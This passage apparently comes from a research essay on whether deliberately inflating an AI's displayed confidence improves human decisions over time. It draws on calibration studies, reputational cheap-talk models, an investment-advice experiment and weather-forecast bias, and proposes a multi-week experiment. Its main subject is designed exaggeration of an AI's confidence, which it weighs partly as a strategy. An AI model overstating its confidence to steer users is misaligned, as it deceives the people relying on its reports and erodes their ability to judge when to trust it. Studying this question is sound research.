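An experienced user reads a displayed 98% as 90%. In log odds, the correction is two-thirds of about 3.80, minus 0.33, which gives 2.20. Few people would do this calculation, but they can make the same correction once they learn that answers marked 98% are wrong about one time in ten.

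Li and Steyvers point out that if people can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence, designers may be able to use less well calibrated AI without harming decisions. By the same reasoning, deliberate inflation is pointless in the long run, because users who can correct for a harmful distortion can also correct for a helpful one.

#### What crowding destroys

Users can't recover all of the original information, because inflation squeezes the highest values together. With the display above, every answer with a true chance of more than about 96% rounds to "100%", so an answer that is wrong one time in thirty looks the same as one that is wrong one time in a thousand. A pharmacist deciding which doses to check would lose the distinction she needs. More decimal places would preserve it, but the difference between 99.7% and 99.9% is easy to overlook.

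A constant display is even worse. It sets a to zero in the formula, so the user can't divide by a to recover the signal. She can learn that the AI is right nine times in ten, but not which answers are doubtful. The two constant displays raised accuracy in a short test where copying every answer was a good strategy, but they would be a bad choice for anyone who could check some of the answers.

#### Incomplete correction

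The gain is most likely to last if users correct for only part of the inflation. People who judged moving dots with an adviser's help made only about 40% of the ideal adjustment for the adviser's usual level of confidence, even with practice and feedback.

If a display raised confidence by 1 in log odds and users discounted 40% of that increase, an answer with a true chance of 80% would appear at 92% and users would read it as 88%, so more than half of the exaggeration would remain. A designer could offset this discount by raising the boost to 1.67, but an answer with a true chance of 90% would then appear at 98%, and displayed values would be even more crowded near the top of the scale.

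The 40% may not apply here, though, since those participants had much less to gain from a full correction than Li and Steyvers's did.

### When people prefer their own answers

How much of the gain survives also depends on why people underuse advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse a simplified user who follows the AI only when its confidence is at least 10 points higher than her own. The best display for her raises the AI's confidence just enough to clear that margin, and only when following the AI would help.

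A hypothetical archivist dates old photographs correctly 70% of the time, and knows it. Her AI is right 78% of the time and displays 78% confidence, which isn't enough to persuade her. If it displayed 81%, she would follow it and get eight more photographs right in every hundred.

Once a user learns that a displayed 81% means the AI is right 78% of the time, whether the gain lasts depends on how she decides to accept its answers. If she compares her own accuracy with what she now believes about the AI's, she goes back to ignoring it, and the gain disappears. If she has got used to accepting anything marked above 80%, the gain lasts as long as the habit does. Learning to read the display doesn't make her less attached to her own answers, but a record showing that she gets 70 in a hundred right and the AI gets 78 might.

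A temporary exaggeration could help her see that record. If she learns only the outcomes of answers that she follows, she can't find out how good the AI is when it displays an honest 78%, because she doesn't follow it. She would try it at an inflated 81%. After a hundred photographs, she would have seen slightly fewer right answers than the display implied, but more than she gets alone. The designer could then remove the inflation, and she might keep following the AI because she had seen it do better than she does. No experiment described here has tested this.

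Ahn and colleagues found that feedback can increase the use of a good AI's advice without any deception. Inflating the AI's displayed confidence may even make people harder to persuade, since *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's. If the archivist's confidence rose from 70% to 75%, the AI would have to show 85% to persuade her.

### When users withdraw their trust

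The algebra assumes that a user who notices the exaggeration will correct for it, but she may instead trust the AI less overall. Inflation makes this more likely because the AI's errors appear with higher displayed confidence. If 100 answers each have an 80% chance of being correct, about 20 will be wrong, but a user who sees 92% on the display will expect only 8 errors.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that inflation earns a user 0.4 cents per interaction while she believes the display. Assume also that once she sees through it, she loses 1.2 cents per interaction, the drop in earnings that Dhuliawala and colleagues found after five confident errors. The total effect of N interactions before exposure and M interactions after it is

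$$0.4N - 1.2M$$

An inflated display produces a net gain only if the user has more than three times as many interactions before the inflation is exposed as after. If she benefits for 300 interactions before exposure, the next 100 cancel everything she gained.

If a user works with the AI for a fixed period, inflating its displayed confidence makes money only if she doesn't see through it in the first three quarters of that period. If she is equally likely to see through it at each interaction, the inflation loses money on average once her chance of doing so at some point in the period exceeds about 45%.

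These figures are only an illustration, because the 0.4 cents is invented and the 1.2 cents comes from an AI that suddenly failed five times in a row. A steady exaggeration might cause a smaller loss, and the loss might fade. If it lasted for 45 questions, as long as the betting game ran after the errors, it would total 54 cents, equal to the gains from 135 interactions. A user who gave up on the AI altogether would lose all the benefit of its advice. If the news reported the inflation, many users might find out on the same day, including those the inflation had been helping.

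Dhuliawala and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study changes over time. That seems right, because Vodrahalli and colleagues measured the benefit of a display that users could not check, while Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the harm after users had checked and been disappointed.

### Advisers who have to be believed again tomorrow

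Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers, who may gain from exaggerating now but need people to listen to them later. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed. She receives private evidence and makes a report. Her audience later sees what happened and judges her ability.

Such an expert usually isn't honest. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is 80%, and a forecaster's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Even when it points to dry weather, rain is still 63% likely, so she does best to predict rain whatever her evidence. Listeners who understand her motive then learn nothing from her forecast. In this simple version of the model, she reports honestly only if the chance of rain before she sees her evidence is between 30% and 70%.

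When evidence comes in finer grades, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that complete honesty is almost never stable. If listeners trusted every detail of a report, the expert would want to pretend she had seen whatever evidence would make her look best, so experts who know their own ability may exaggerate their beliefs. Listeners can therefore trust only a coarse version of the message, such as "likely" or "unlikely".

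The model assumes that listeners already understand the expert's strategy, so it describes the eventual outcome but not how quickly people reach it. It suggests that users who understand how an AI inflates its displayed confidence wouldn't simply believe the figures. However, an AI with a fixed formula is easier to see through than a human expert, because it can't adjust its exaggeration to its audience from one answer to the next.

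Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied a related problem with 690 people in a laboratory, in groups of six. Five investors each chose whether to keep 7 units of money or invest them. Each person who invested received one unit for every investor who took part, plus the project's quality, which ranged from 0 to 5. The sixth person, the adviser, received a hint about the quality, usually 80% accurate, and recommended investing or not. Advisers earned most when everyone invested, provided the project's quality was above 0. But a project of quality 1 paid each investor only 6 units even if all five invested, so advisers had a reason to oversell it.

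After ten rounds without advice, the groups played twenty rounds with it, and investors saw the true quality after each one. When an adviser recommended a project that turned out to have a quality of 0 or 1, an estimated 0.7 fewer of the five investors invested at each of the next two recommendations. By the third, the drop was smaller and no longer significant.

Among groups that had invested little before they had an adviser, the advisers who earned the most showed restraint, recommending investment only when the hint was 2 or more. Cooper and colleagues warn that advisers chose their own rules, so other differences between them could have affected their earnings.

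A version with an automated adviser avoids that problem and is the closest parallel to a strategic display. A computer recommended every project unless the hint was 0. Investors knew it followed a fixed rule but not what the rule was. If they had always followed its advice, the adviser would have earned 9.47 units per round on average. It actually earned 5.05, not reliably more than the 4.74 that human advisers earned in the standard version. Investors followed the automated advice 67% of the time and human advice 80% of the time. With the automated adviser, they earned 6.91 units per round, slightly less than the 7 they could have earned by never investing.

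Advisers who had given bad recommendations also had less influence over new groups, who could see the advisers' records. When advisers with no bad recommendations told a new group to invest, an average of 4.08 of the five investors did so, compared with 2.92 for advisers with two or more bad recommendations.

This is good evidence that a fixed policy of overselling can fail once people see the results, but the danger is probably smaller for an AI display. Investors needed others to invest too, so one person's doubts could make everyone else more cautious. Even investors who saw the same hint as the adviser followed recommendations about as much as those who didn't, so the advice helped them coordinate as well as informing them. Someone using an AI alone doesn't need to consider whether others will follow it. The computer's recommendations also served the adviser's interests at the investors'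 expense, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues tuned their display to help its users.

Influence can also outlast trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a robot repeatedly met a person in traffic and tried to get the person to let it merge. A purely manipulative version kept succeeding but had the lowest trust rating, a median of 2. A version that adapted its behaviour influenced people about as well and was rated 3, and one that openly gave way was rated 5. This result may not carry over to displayed confidence, because drivers may yield to a robot they distrust in order to avoid a crash, while users can ignore a percentage they distrust.

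### Rain forecasts and false alarms

Weather forecasts come closer to daily use of an AI. People see a probability, make a decision and soon find out what happened, and they often repeat this for years. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of the company's rain forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States over 14 months.

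The Weather Channel's forecasts overstated the chance of rain, especially when the chance they gave was low. Its same-day forecasts gave an average chance of 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. When they gave a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

The Weather Channel's website had over 20 million users a month, so an inflated display can evidently remain popular. But Bickel and Kim studied only the forecasts, so their results don't show how users responded. Regular users may have learned that a 20% forecast meant almost no chance of rain, or they may have carried umbrellas unnecessarily. A user who kept a tally would need about 35 forecasts of 20%, or four months of daily checking, to detect the bias. Most people don't keep a tally, and carrying an umbrella unnecessarily gives them little reason to start.

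The bias may not have been deliberate either. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer adjusted the percentage to match. Bickel and Kim suggest that this procedure caused some of the bias.

In an experiment reported in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. False alarms made them less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. So people may put up with a fair number of exaggerated warnings before they stop listening.

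*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of forecasts in a decision game, compares firm recommendations with probabilities. Probabilities were better at getting people to take precautions, because the false certainty of firm recommendations made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Firm recommendations were better at getting people to carry on as normal. Forecasts that combined the two had most of the benefits of both.

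An AI could do the same by showing the archivist 78% instead of 81% and adding that she should use its answer because it is right more often than she is. Outcomes would confirm both statements, so she would have no reason to start discounting them. This approach is a better candidate for long-term use, though the forecasting study doesn't establish that it would work as well as inflating the number.

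### An experiment that could settle the question

No experiment described here gives people a deliberately inflated AI display together with feedback over many questions or several sessions. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would answer each question, see the AI's answer and confidence, and then answer again, as in Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. They would answer a hundred questions a week for five weeks. The AI would be more accurate than they are, but its confidence, like that of current language models, would distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well.

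The researchers would randomly assign the display (calibrated, inflated, or calibrated with a recommendation) and whether participants see outcomes. From time to time, they would ask participants how likely the AI's answer was to be right, to track how they read the percentages. In the fifth week, everyone would switch to the calibrated display without being told. Among people who see outcomes, the possible explanations predict different results for those who started with the inflated display, compared with those who had the calibrated one throughout:

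| What users do | First week | Fourth week | Fifth week, after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taking the display at face value | More accurate | More accurate | Equally accurate |
| Learn to correct it | More accurate | Equally accurate | Less accurate at first, because they still discount figures that are now honest |
| Withdraw their trust | More accurate | Less accurate | Less accurate, with little belief in the AI at any level of confidence |

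Participants should also be free to stop consulting the AI, since the betting game couldn't show whether people would abandon it. The study would have to be larger than the original. If people's weekly scores typically vary by about 8 points, forty people per group would be enough to reliably detect a gain of 5 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points, which is close to what Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulation predicted, would take about 250 per group.
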